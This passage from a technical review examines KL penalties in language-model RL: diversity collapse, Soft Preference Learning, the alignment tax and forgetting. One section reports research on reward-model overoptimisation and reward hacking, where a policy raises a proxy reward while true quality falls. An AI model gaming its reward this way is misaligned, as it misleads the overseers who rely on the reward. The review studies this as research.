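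They also suggest that the ideal policy would nearly always choose the same one of two synonyms, even if people barely prefer it. The table supports this at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, however, a 52% preference leads the policy to choose the preferred synonym 69% of the time, which would keep much of the variety in wording. If people had no preference at all, the policy would keep the reference model's mix at any β.

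The match with the raters at β = 1 holds only while the rewards keep their fitted scale. The result also doesn't show that matching the raters is desirable. In HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues trained on, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that is probably noise. Where disagreement is noise, exaggerating the majority preference improves the answers, as taking a vote would. But nothing in the objective distinguishes careless raters from people with a different opinion.

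### When several answers are equally good

Verifiable rewards seem to avoid the problem, since every correct answer earns the same. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined this case by comparing two responses under the ideal policy. The sum Z cancels, which leaves

log [ π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ] = log [ ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

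If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, their relative probability under the objective's optimal policy depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as likely.

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ideal policy keeps the reference's odds at every β. Suppose the reference model solves a geometry problem by a common method 40% of the time, by a rare method 0.4% of the time, and otherwise fails. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy almost never fails, and it uses the common method 99% of the time and the rare one 1%. The rare method has become more frequent, but the odds against it are still 100 to 1.

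When responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which difference matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a small example in which one group of responses had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1.0, but each response in the first group was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference as each in the second. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.25/ln(6.7), or about 0.13. In their runs, the trained policy preferred the more likely responses at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward ones at β = 0.10.

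A forward-KL penalty might seem to be a remedy, since it penalises omissions heavily. Its ideal policy is

β · ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. With equal rewards the denominators are equal, so the reference's odds again survive unchanged and rare correct answers stay rare. With unequal rewards, forward KL is much gentler: in the earlier two-answer example, it left the worse answer with 2.4%, against about two in a billion under the usual penalty. So forward KL reduces the exaggeration of reward differences, but it does not raise the share of a correct answer that the reference rarely gives.

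To raise that share, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the good response z that the reference finds likeliest and gives every response above a chosen quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β · ( log ρ(z) − log ρ(y) )

The bonus is larger for less likely responses. In the ideal policy it cancels the factor ρ(y) exactly, so all responses above the threshold end up equally likely. For ordinary writing tasks, a policy that reached this target would mostly give awkward answers, because there are far more awkward correct answers than natural ones. In practice the policy learns only from responses it samples, and training usually stops long before the policy reaches the target.

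The experiments with MARA had mixed results. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and tested it on creative questions. The starting model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.88 after RLOO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the direction of the KL. Standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.62 stands out. Diversity of meaning, measured from numerical representations of the text, fell from 0.220 to 0.192 under RLOO, and MARA did not restore it. In drug design, MARA found more high-scoring molecules on average than the existing method, but was about equal or slightly worse on broader measures of chemical variety.

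### Losing answers that the ideal policy keeps

Whether the equal-reward case counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. By that standard, a policy that keeps odds of 100 to 1 against a correct method has failed. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they go further and state that the objective "by construction induces diversity collapse". Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe the same property as a virtue. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference with its wrong answers filtered out and its correct answers in the same proportions relative to each other. They point out that this is the closest distribution to the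 reference that is always correct.

The second description is better for judging what a penalty preserves. A method that the reference uses once in a hundred successes was already rare before reinforcement learning, so its rarity afterwards is not a loss. Someone who samples many answers should even get better results from the ideal policy than from the reference. At β = 0.05, if the reference finds a correct answer once in a million attempts, the ideal policy finds one more than 99% of the time. If a trained model can no longer solve problems that its reference solved occasionally, the ideal policy for a correct-or-incorrect reward cannot explain the loss.

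GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number, with a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted "1" or "2" and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number. Most settled on "1", which the starting model preferred, but some settled on "2". Under MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. Because the two rewards were equal, the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalised objective would have kept the starting model's odds and still preferred "1". The runs that settled on "2" therefore lost diversity because of how training went, rather than from the objective itself.

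The objective barely penalises such losses. J(π) falls short of its maximum by β · KL(π ‖ π*), so a policy that drops one of two equally likely correct answers scores β · ln 2 below the maximum. That is 0.035 at β = 0.05 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If one answer happens to appear more often in the early samples, training reinforces it more often, and this can easily outweigh so small a penalty. At β = 0, a policy that gives only one of the answers scores the same as a policy that gives both.

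Kruszewski and colleagues blame lost diversity on the direction of the divergence KL(π ‖ π*), which, like any reverse KL, penalises the policy only lightly for omitting outputs that the target includes. They replaced it with a family of divergences that runs from this reverse KL to the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π). Unlike a forward-KL penalty, this changes how the policy approaches the target but not the target itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested it on 200 others. Settings near the forward end solved the most problems within 256 attempts, while settings near the reverse end succeeded most often on the first attempt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also regard the divergence as a neglected remedy for lost diversity.

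GX-Chen and colleagues object that the usual contrast between the two directions of KL comes from models too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model trained to the optimum would match the target under either divergence. That is correct, but training runs stop short of the optimum, and the Lean results suggest that the choice of divergence then matters in practice.

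### Why a non-zero probability is not diversity

Some proofs seem to rule out collapse. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference could produce. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to insert mistakes into mathematical solutions and another to catch them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for each. They argue that the penalty and bonus prevent mode collapse because the optimal policy provably gives every action a non-zero probability.

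The KL-penalised optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model can produce, but that probability can be too small to keep outputs diverse. In the example with 80% of raters and β = 0.1, the minority answer has a probability of about one in a million, so a user would need almost 730,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it once. Entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, would fall from 0.69 nats to about 0.00001. Even a policy trained without any penalty gives every answer a nonzero probability, apart from rounding, because language models compute token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero.

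Conversely, a policy can rule out many responses and stay diverse. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear. Its target distribution gives every response with a swear word zero probability and rescales the rest, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Diversity depends on how evenly the policy spreads probability over acceptable responses, and a proof that no probability reaches zero doesn't establish that.

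### Whether the KL term causes the collapse

The ideal policy returns to the reference, with all its diversity, as β grows without limit, and keeps only the highest-scoring responses as β falls to zero. Removing the KL term therefore makes collapse worse, so Slocum and colleagues' attribution of lost diversity to the penalty itself is hard to accept as a causal claim. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common successes earn less and the policy ends up choosing outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

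The analysis by Slocum and colleagues supports a narrower claim. The KL divergence has two parts:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = H(π, ρ) − H(π)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, and H(π, ρ) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy produces text that is unlikely under the reference. Subtracting β times the KL therefore rewards entropy and penalises text that is unlikely under the reference, each with weight β. The entropy term spreads probability across responses, but the cross-entropy term alone would favour the single response that is most likely under the reference, so that term pushes towards less diverse outputs.

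Because β controls both parts, a developer cannot strengthen the first without strengthening the second. A β of 1 would match the raters' 80–20 split, but it would also hold the policy close to the reference on everything else, including habits that the training was meant to change. A β of 0.1 leaves the policy free to learn but exaggerates majorities. The objective therefore favours narrow outputs when β is small relative to the differences in reward, and raising β to correct this also limits what training can change.

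### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues propose a method with two coefficients, Soft Preference Learning (SPL). Its objective is

E[ r(y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, ρ)

and its ideal policy is proportional to

ρ(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α = β gives the ordinary KL penalty. If α = 1 and the reference model gives the responses equal probability, the optimal policy matches the raters' split for any β. For training, Slocum and colleagues used a version of the DPO loss with the same optimal policy.

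The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses, flattening their distribution while keeping them in the same order of likelihood. Ordinary temperature scaling flattens each next-token distribution separately, so the chance of at least one nonsensical token grows with the length of the answer.

However, it flattens the whole reference distribution, including the low probabilities the reference assigns to bad text. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, odds of a million to one against a response under the reference shrink to about 4 to 1, unless the reward also penalises it. Full proportional representation would therefore remove most of the protection for fluency. Slocum and colleagues found the best results at settings between the ordinary penalty and α = 1, and found that quality fell at high temperatures.

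They tested diversity by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and ratios from 1 to 11, then sampling 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity, and in all nine combinations SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling. In six of the nine, SPL beat every sampling method they tried, including methods that cut off unlikely tokens. On 60 political statements, with 32 answers to each, SPL's answers at a ratio of 2 varied in stance about as much as DPO's at a token temperature of 1.4, and more than plain DPO's. The SPL answers stayed readable, while the high-temperature DPO answers broke down into fragments of code and foreign words. Several of these measures relied on another language model's judgments, and one of them scored low-quality responses as less diverse, so the comparisons are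 less exact than they appear.

The mathematics tests have a clearer standard of success. Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B SFT model on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, then sampled 128 answers to each of 400 problems, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from the harder MATH set. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of the 128 answers was correct. The numbers in the headings are temperatures, which apply to each token for DPO and to each response for SPL.

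| Problems | DPO, 1.0 | DPO, 1.1 | SPL, 1.1 | SPL, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, easy | 92.8 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 86.1 |

On hard GSM8K problems, SPL gained almost ten percentage points over plain DPO, and it needed 84 samples to match what DPO achieved with 128. But ordinary temperature scaling supplied more than half of that gain, and SPL with a ratio of 1.2 did worse than plain DPO. On medium problems, plain DPO was best throughout. Diversity also reduced accuracy on the first attempt. On easy GSM8K problems, a single sample was correct 34% of the time for DPO and 24% for SPL with a ratio of 1.1. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which removes tokens that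 are unlikely relative to the most likely token, DPO led on hard GSM8K and SPL on hard MATH.

These gains probably have little to do with proportional representation. At a ratio of 1.1, the ideal policy would still be about 300,000 times as likely to give the answer that 80% of raters prefer as the alternative. The extra variety must come from choices on which raters are more evenly split, or from policies that were still far from the ideal after one pass over the data. In the samples, SPL had the simpler effect of reducing repetition. Between 30% and 40% of DPO's solutions repeated earlier ones, and SPL produced 17% more unique solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

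Slocum and colleagues also measured calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. DPO with β = 0.1 had a clearly higher ECE than the SFT model it started from. Raising α/β lowered the ECE, which soon fell below the SFT model's. Accuracy was similar to DPO's, and higher at ratios slightly above 1. This supports the argument that the ordinary penalty leaves a policy overconfident, though ordinary temperature scaling also works well for single-letter answers. The theory predicts a different kind of calibration from the one these benchmarks measure. At α = 1, with an indifferent reference, the policy's probabilities match the share of raters who prefer each answer, so if 80% of raters believed a misconception, the ideal policy would repeat it 80% of the time.

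## Does raising the KL penalty prevent losses on capability benchmarks?

The ideal policy specifies how a model should respond to the training prompts. Capability benchmarks use other prompts, so only experiments can show whether a larger β protects benchmark scores. In the best-known experiment, from the InstructGPT project, raising β a hundredfold did not restore the lost scores.

### InstructGPT's losses

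Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using PPO and a β of 0.02. They tested the models on public benchmarks both with a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot) and without any (zero-shot). These are few-shot scores for the largest models:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
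| DROP (questions about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a claim) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The KL penalty was the PPO models' only safeguard against capability losses, while the PPO-ptx models were also trained on pretraining text. The first three tasks are scored by how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, and translation is scored by overlap with a human translation. The last two rows give accuracy.

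After RLHF with the KL penalty alone, the largest model scored almost 18 points lower on SQuADv2 and 13 lower on translation. It improved on RTE, and the share of its TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%.

The SFT model in the table also translated worse than GPT-3, but this doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning caused part of the damage, because reinforcement learning started from different SFT models. The researchers trained those for two passes over the example answers rather than sixteen, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. At 1.3 billion parameters, the starting model, which was also the reference model for the KL penalty, scored higher than GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2, and the policy's scores then declined during reinforcement learning.

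### Raising β a hundredfold

Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a stronger penalty could repair the losses. They switched off the pretraining updates and raised β in steps up to 2.0 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. At that value, moving an answer from 70% to 99% would have to add 0.62 units of reward to offset the penalty, compared with 0.006 at the default. The reward on held-out prompts fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered.

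The choice of reference model doesn't explain this failure. In the sweep, the researchers measured KL from pretrained GPT-3, whose scores they wanted to restore, and they report similar results with the usual reference model.

Training on pretraining text worked much better. On the same small model, a weight of 20 or more on the pretraining updates restored both scores. Larger weights reduced the reward somewhat but hardly changed people's ratings of the responses. The researchers chose a weight of 27.8 for all three model sizes.

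The sweep is strong evidence against the idea that a large enough KL penalty will preserve any capability the reference model has. But it is one experiment on a small model and two benchmarks, and it relates the scores to β rather than to the KL that each run reached. PPO may also have had trouble finding the best policy at β = 2, because it estimates the penalty from single responses, and making β 100 times larger makes the noise from those estimates 100 times larger too.

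In InstructGPT, the pretraining text was the main protection against benchmark losses, but the KL penalty still helped keep responses good on customers' prompts. Even with pretraining text in the mix, people gave poor ratings to models trained with β = 0 and β = 2, and the best ratings came at about 0.01 to 0.02.

### Why replaying pretraining text reaches further

The PPO-ptx objective adds one term to the penalised objective:

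γ · E[ log π(x) ]

where x is now a passage from the pretraining corpus and γ is the weight. As in pretraining, maximising this term minimises the forward KL from the corpus to the policy.

The main advantage of this term is that it covers kinds of text that were rare in the customer prompts. About 46% of those prompts asked for open-ended writing and 11% for brainstorming, while only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text. More than 96% of the training data was in English. The KL penalty therefore compared the two models on few reading comprehension prompts and hardly any French ones.

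Suppose an update meant to improve stories also lowers the probability of a correct French translation of some sentence from 60% to 40%. If no training prompt asks for a translation, this drop doesn't change the KL penalty. But if the replayed text includes the sentence in both languages, the loss on the translation rises by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 nats, and the next update pushes the probability back up.

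Replay minimises a forward KL, so it also raises the probability of text that the policy has stopped writing. The usual KL penalty does little to discourage the policy from dropping such text.

This protection doubled the training time for Ouyang and colleagues, who used eight pretraining examples for every response in reinforcement learning. When they used only four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training.

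Even with replay, the largest PPO-ptx model scored three points below GPT-3 on few-shot translation, and it scored 15.2 on zero-shot DROP, against GPT-3's 27.5. The SFT model scored 15.8 on DROP, so supervised fine-tuning alone can produce nearly all of that loss. Some of the loss may come from how fine-tuned models phrase their answers, since extra words lower the score.

*Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives a more favourable account of the penalty. Alibaba's developers trained Qwen using PPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) and pretraining updates. With their reward model, they judged the penalty strong enough to counter the alignment tax on common sense and reading comprehension, but did not claim this for code or mathematics. They also found that weighting the pretraining updates too heavily held back alignment, while weighting them too lightly hardly reduced the tax.

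InstructGPT's losses were worst on reading comprehension, so the two reports disagree about how well a KL penalty protects it. The difference may come from the reward model. If optimizing a reward wouldn't harm reading comprehension anyway, a modest penalty will appear to protect it.

### Averaging the weights

A developer can also protect old skills by acting on the model's weights, which affects its behaviour on every prompt. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested the simplest such method, model averaging. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

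(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

for some α between 0 and 1. It needs no further training, and a developer can try many values of α on one finished model.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations and then trained it to be helpful and harmless. In each round of their main method, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

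To compare remedies, they plotted benchmark scores against reward. This is fairer than comparing single models, because any method can reduce forgetting by training less. Model averaging gave better benchmark scores at the same reward than nearly all the other methods, including stopping training early, penalising changes in the weights, and penalising squared differences between the old and new models' outputs.

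In separate PPO tests of the KL penalty, with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a larger β reduced forgetting to some extent, but averaging was much more effective at the same reward. Raising the penalty therefore sacrifices more reward for the same protection than averaging does, and averaging requires almost no resources to apply.

The comparison leaves out weak penalties because PPO was unstable with them. When the penalty coefficient β was between 0.05 and 0.3, smaller values led to a higher final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward, and this held across more than 20 runs. Collapsed models suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences. This is further evidence that the penalty keeps responses usable even where it preserves other skills poorly.

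Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with replaying up to 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text, which is four times the amount of RLHF data but only about 0.13% of OpenLLaMA's pretraining corpus. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that such a small sample contains too little text relevant to some skills. Replay also restored few-shot reading comprehension more fully than translation in InstructGPT.

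One explanation for why averaging works is that the two models rely on partly different features of the text. Any single feature can mislead, but the averaged model uses both sets of features, which are less likely to fail together. The benefit should be greatest where the old and new tasks are similar, probably in the early layers, which represent words and other basic properties of text.

To test this, they averaged one third of the 26 layers at a time. Averaging only the first third improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. A developer can therefore avoid some of the alignment tax without giving up reward.

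They then chose a separate ratio for each third of the layers and applied this version to Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, while common sense barely changed. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. A second model, Zephyr-7B-Gemma, showed similar gains on the benchmarks, but its win rate hardly rose. These improvements are small, and without scores from before DPO, the share of the original loss they recovered is unknown.

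Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, periodically replaces the policy during training with a moving average of its recent weights, then restarts that average from the initial model. Lin and colleagues tested a moving-average method that they credit to this work and found that it gave a worse trade-off than averaging the weights of the initial and final models.

### Limiting which changes training can make

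Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to some of the layers. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used it to train LLaMA 7B with PPO, changing about 0.2% as many parameters as the full model has. They then varied the penalty, with β fixed at 0.02, and measured how often automated judges preferred the responses to those of an older OpenAI model:

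| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 37.0% |
| PPO with LoRA and the usual KL penalty | 46.7% |
| PPO with LoRA and no penalty | 48.2% |
| PPO with LoRA and a symmetric divergence penalty | 49.8% |

Removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate. The researchers suggest that LoRA itself keeps the model close enough to its starting point. They also report that PPO made responses less factual and that LoRA largely prevented this. However, they lacked the hardware to train the full model without a penalty, so they could not test whether LoRA made the penalty unnecessary. A win rate on instructions is also weak evidence about translation or arithmetic.

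Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that a KL penalty is a soft constraint, which discourages change in general without targeting the changes that damage other skills. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, controls the direction of each change instead. It uses small sets of examples of skills worth keeping, such as reasoning and coding. For each set, it computes the direction of weight change that would alter the model's loss. It then removes those directions from every safety update, and recomputes them at intervals as the model changes.

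Suppose a model has only two weights and the safety update would move them by (3, 4). If changing the first weight damages coding and changing the second does not, halving the update to (1.5, 2) halves both the damage to coding and the progress on safety. Projection changes the update to (0, 4), which keeps all the progress that doesn't damage coding. Coding ability then stays approximately the same after a small step, but errors can build up over many steps.

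The researchers trained two models for safety, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. Projection raised the average gain over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages combine four safety benchmarks with six benchmarks for truthfulness, knowledge, helpfulness and robustness, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from preserved capability.

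The results also don't show that projection outperforms a stronger KL penalty, because the listed comparisons were with model merging, LoRA and mixing in general data. Projection and replay both require someone to choose examples of the skills to protect, and neither directly protects a skill missing from those examples.

### Do larger models lose less?

The best-known evidence that larger models lose little in RLHF comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Small models did worse on benchmarks after RLHF, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better zero-shot and about equally well few-shot. The KL penalty probably contributed little to the larger models' good results, because its coefficient β was only 0.001. A weak penalty might therefore be enough for larger models.

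InstructGPT's results by size show a different pattern. These are the changes in few-shot score between GPT-3 and the PPO model of the same size, with no pretraining text in the updates:

| Benchmark | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| QuAC | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.4 |
| French-to-English translation | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 |
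| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

The largest model lost the most on all of these benchmarks, and the middle one lost the least. The largest model's higher original scores explain only part of this, because on SQuADv2 it also lost a larger share of its score (26%, compared with 18% for the smallest model and 16% for the middle one).

The two projects used different prompts, reward models, benchmarks and training settings, any of which could matter more than model size. The InstructGPT results still show that scale alone does not remove the benchmark losses. The largest InstructGPT model matched GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP when its updates included pretraining text, so the training method made more difference than the number of parameters.

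Some developers of recent reasoning models leave out the KL term, so they evidently do not consider it essential for keeping a large model capable. However, these models are trained on mathematics and code rather than on human preferences.

### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

Training for fewer steps also keeps a model close to the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the quality of responses as training for fewer steps. To measure quality cheaply, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to imitate it, and trained policies on the proxies.

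As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance, and a and b are constants that depend on such things as the size of the proxy. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If a were three times b, for instance, the peak would be at d = 7.4, or about 55 nats.

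Gao and colleagues ran their main experiments without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths to a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward still depended only on the KL distance. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL distance on the same curve. At best, then, the penalty could hold the policy near the peak, but someone tracking the gold reward could do the same by stopping training there. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, which slowed the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty.

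However, two policies with the same gold reward and KL can differ in other ways. In the same experiments, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised ones at a given KL, which is evidence that they did differ. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move a long way in KL without changing either reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

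There is a theoretical reason to expect penalised runs to differ from runs that stop early. For a given KL, the policy with the highest average proxy reward is one that is optimal under the penalty for some β. A penalised run that continues for long enough should therefore undo changes on the training prompts that add to the KL without raising the reward, whereas a run that stops early keeps them. On other prompts, the run that stops early could do better, because a penalised run usually takes more steps, and each step can disturb skills that the penalty does not measure.

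Experiments with moving the reference model also show that the path training takes to a target policy matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. Let ρ be the original reference, r the reward and β the KL coefficient. If each round reaches its ideal policy, the first ends at ρ · exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to 1. The second ends at ρ · exp(2r/β), also rescaled, which is the ideal policy for the original reference with β halved. By round i, the resets have the same target as a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/i.

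Resets nevertheless gave a higher gold reward than lowering β on that schedule, which in turn did better than keeping β fixed. Since resetting and lowering β had the same ideal policy, the difference between them must come from how training approached it.

None of these experiments settles whether a KL penalty preserves more capability than early stopping. Lin and colleagues compared both with model averaging, but they used PPO to test the penalty and repeated fine-tuning on the best responses to test early stopping. A direct test would train one model with a penalty and another without, stop the second when it reached the same gold reward as the first, and compare their scores on tasks outside the training prompts.

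## Does distance in KL predict what a model forgets?

The InstructGPT sweep varied β, but other researchers have measured the KL distance itself. They fine-tune a model in many different ways, often without any penalty, and check whether the versions furthest from the original have also forgotten the most. One such study found a close relationship between distance and forgetting. This is the best experimental evidence that staying close in KL preserves capability, though later work has found exceptions.

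### Learning a new task, losing old ones

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They taught the model one new task at a time: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions or using software tools. Stronger models wrote the example answers for the supervised runs on mathematics and chemistry. The reinforcement-learning runs used the same prompts, the GRPO algorithm and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

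To measure forgetting, they tested the models on HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, Winogrande (common sense), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (programming). They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task scores at each level of new-task accuracy.

The model's scores on old tasks hardly changed as it learned new ones through reinforcement learning, but they fell under supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest after training on mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the old tasks. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same contrast in tests of opening and closing drawers.

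### The search for a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. Language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so they built a small substitute called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network takes a picture of a handwritten digit as input and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, every even digit is correct. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on classifying pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how far its accuracy on clothing fell.

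They collected about 500 networks per method and fitted a curve to forgetting against each candidate predictor. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL from the starting network | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Squared distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
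| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Supervised and reinforcement-learning runs fell on the same curve of forgetting against forward KL. Two arbitrary sets of supervised labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but both also fell on that curve. The fit was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71), and the researchers attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

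The study measured the KL only on inputs from the new task, as a KL penalty does. If the relationship between this KL and forgetting holds generally, drift on the training prompts is at least a good gauge of forgetting on other tasks. The usual penalty uses the reverse KL, which predicted forgetting almost as well as the forward KL.

### Training on the closest correct labels

The correlation between KL and forgetting may not be causal, because a high learning rate can increase both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the KL deliberately by choosing the labels.

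Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 18% and the odd digits 10% in total. The closest distribution that is always correct gives each even digit 20%, which is its original probability divided by 0.9. The reverse KL from the starting network is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. Labelling every even picture "0" is also always correct, but its reverse KL is ln(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats.

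The researchers trained networks with supervised learning on labels drawn from the closest correct distribution, which they call the oracle. These networks forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. Other networks, trained on the outputs of a network that had gone through reinforcement learning, matched its balance of learning and forgetting. So in this small setting, that balance depended on the distribution a network learned rather than the algorithm used to train it.

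### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the smaller KL. It is on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just sampled, and it lowers the probability of wrong responses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. Another that used right and wrong answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Both on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with less KL than the other two.

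Their theorem describes an idealised version of this process, which repeats two steps:

1. Keep the current policy's correct responses, drop the wrong ones and rescale. This gives the closest always-correct distribution to the current policy in reverse KL.
2. Fit the policy to that distribution as well as the model can.

Under certain assumptions, the process converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent.

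Most training stops short of perfect accuracy. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a formula for that case. If training raises the success rate from z to α, then

KL(π ‖ ρ) = α · ln(α/z) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/(1 − z)) + α · K₊ + (1 − α) · K₋

where K₊ is the KL between the new and old distributions over correct responses alone, and K₋ is the same for wrong responses. The first two terms are unavoidable: going from 20% to 80% costs 0.83 nats. The last two are avoidable, because they measure changes that don't affect the success rate. The theorem implies that on-policy training tends to keep the avoidable part small. *Denser ≠ Better* also notes that the theorem concerns the reverse KL while the forgetting results use the forward KL, and it proves a forward counterpart. The same policy minimises both at a given success rate.

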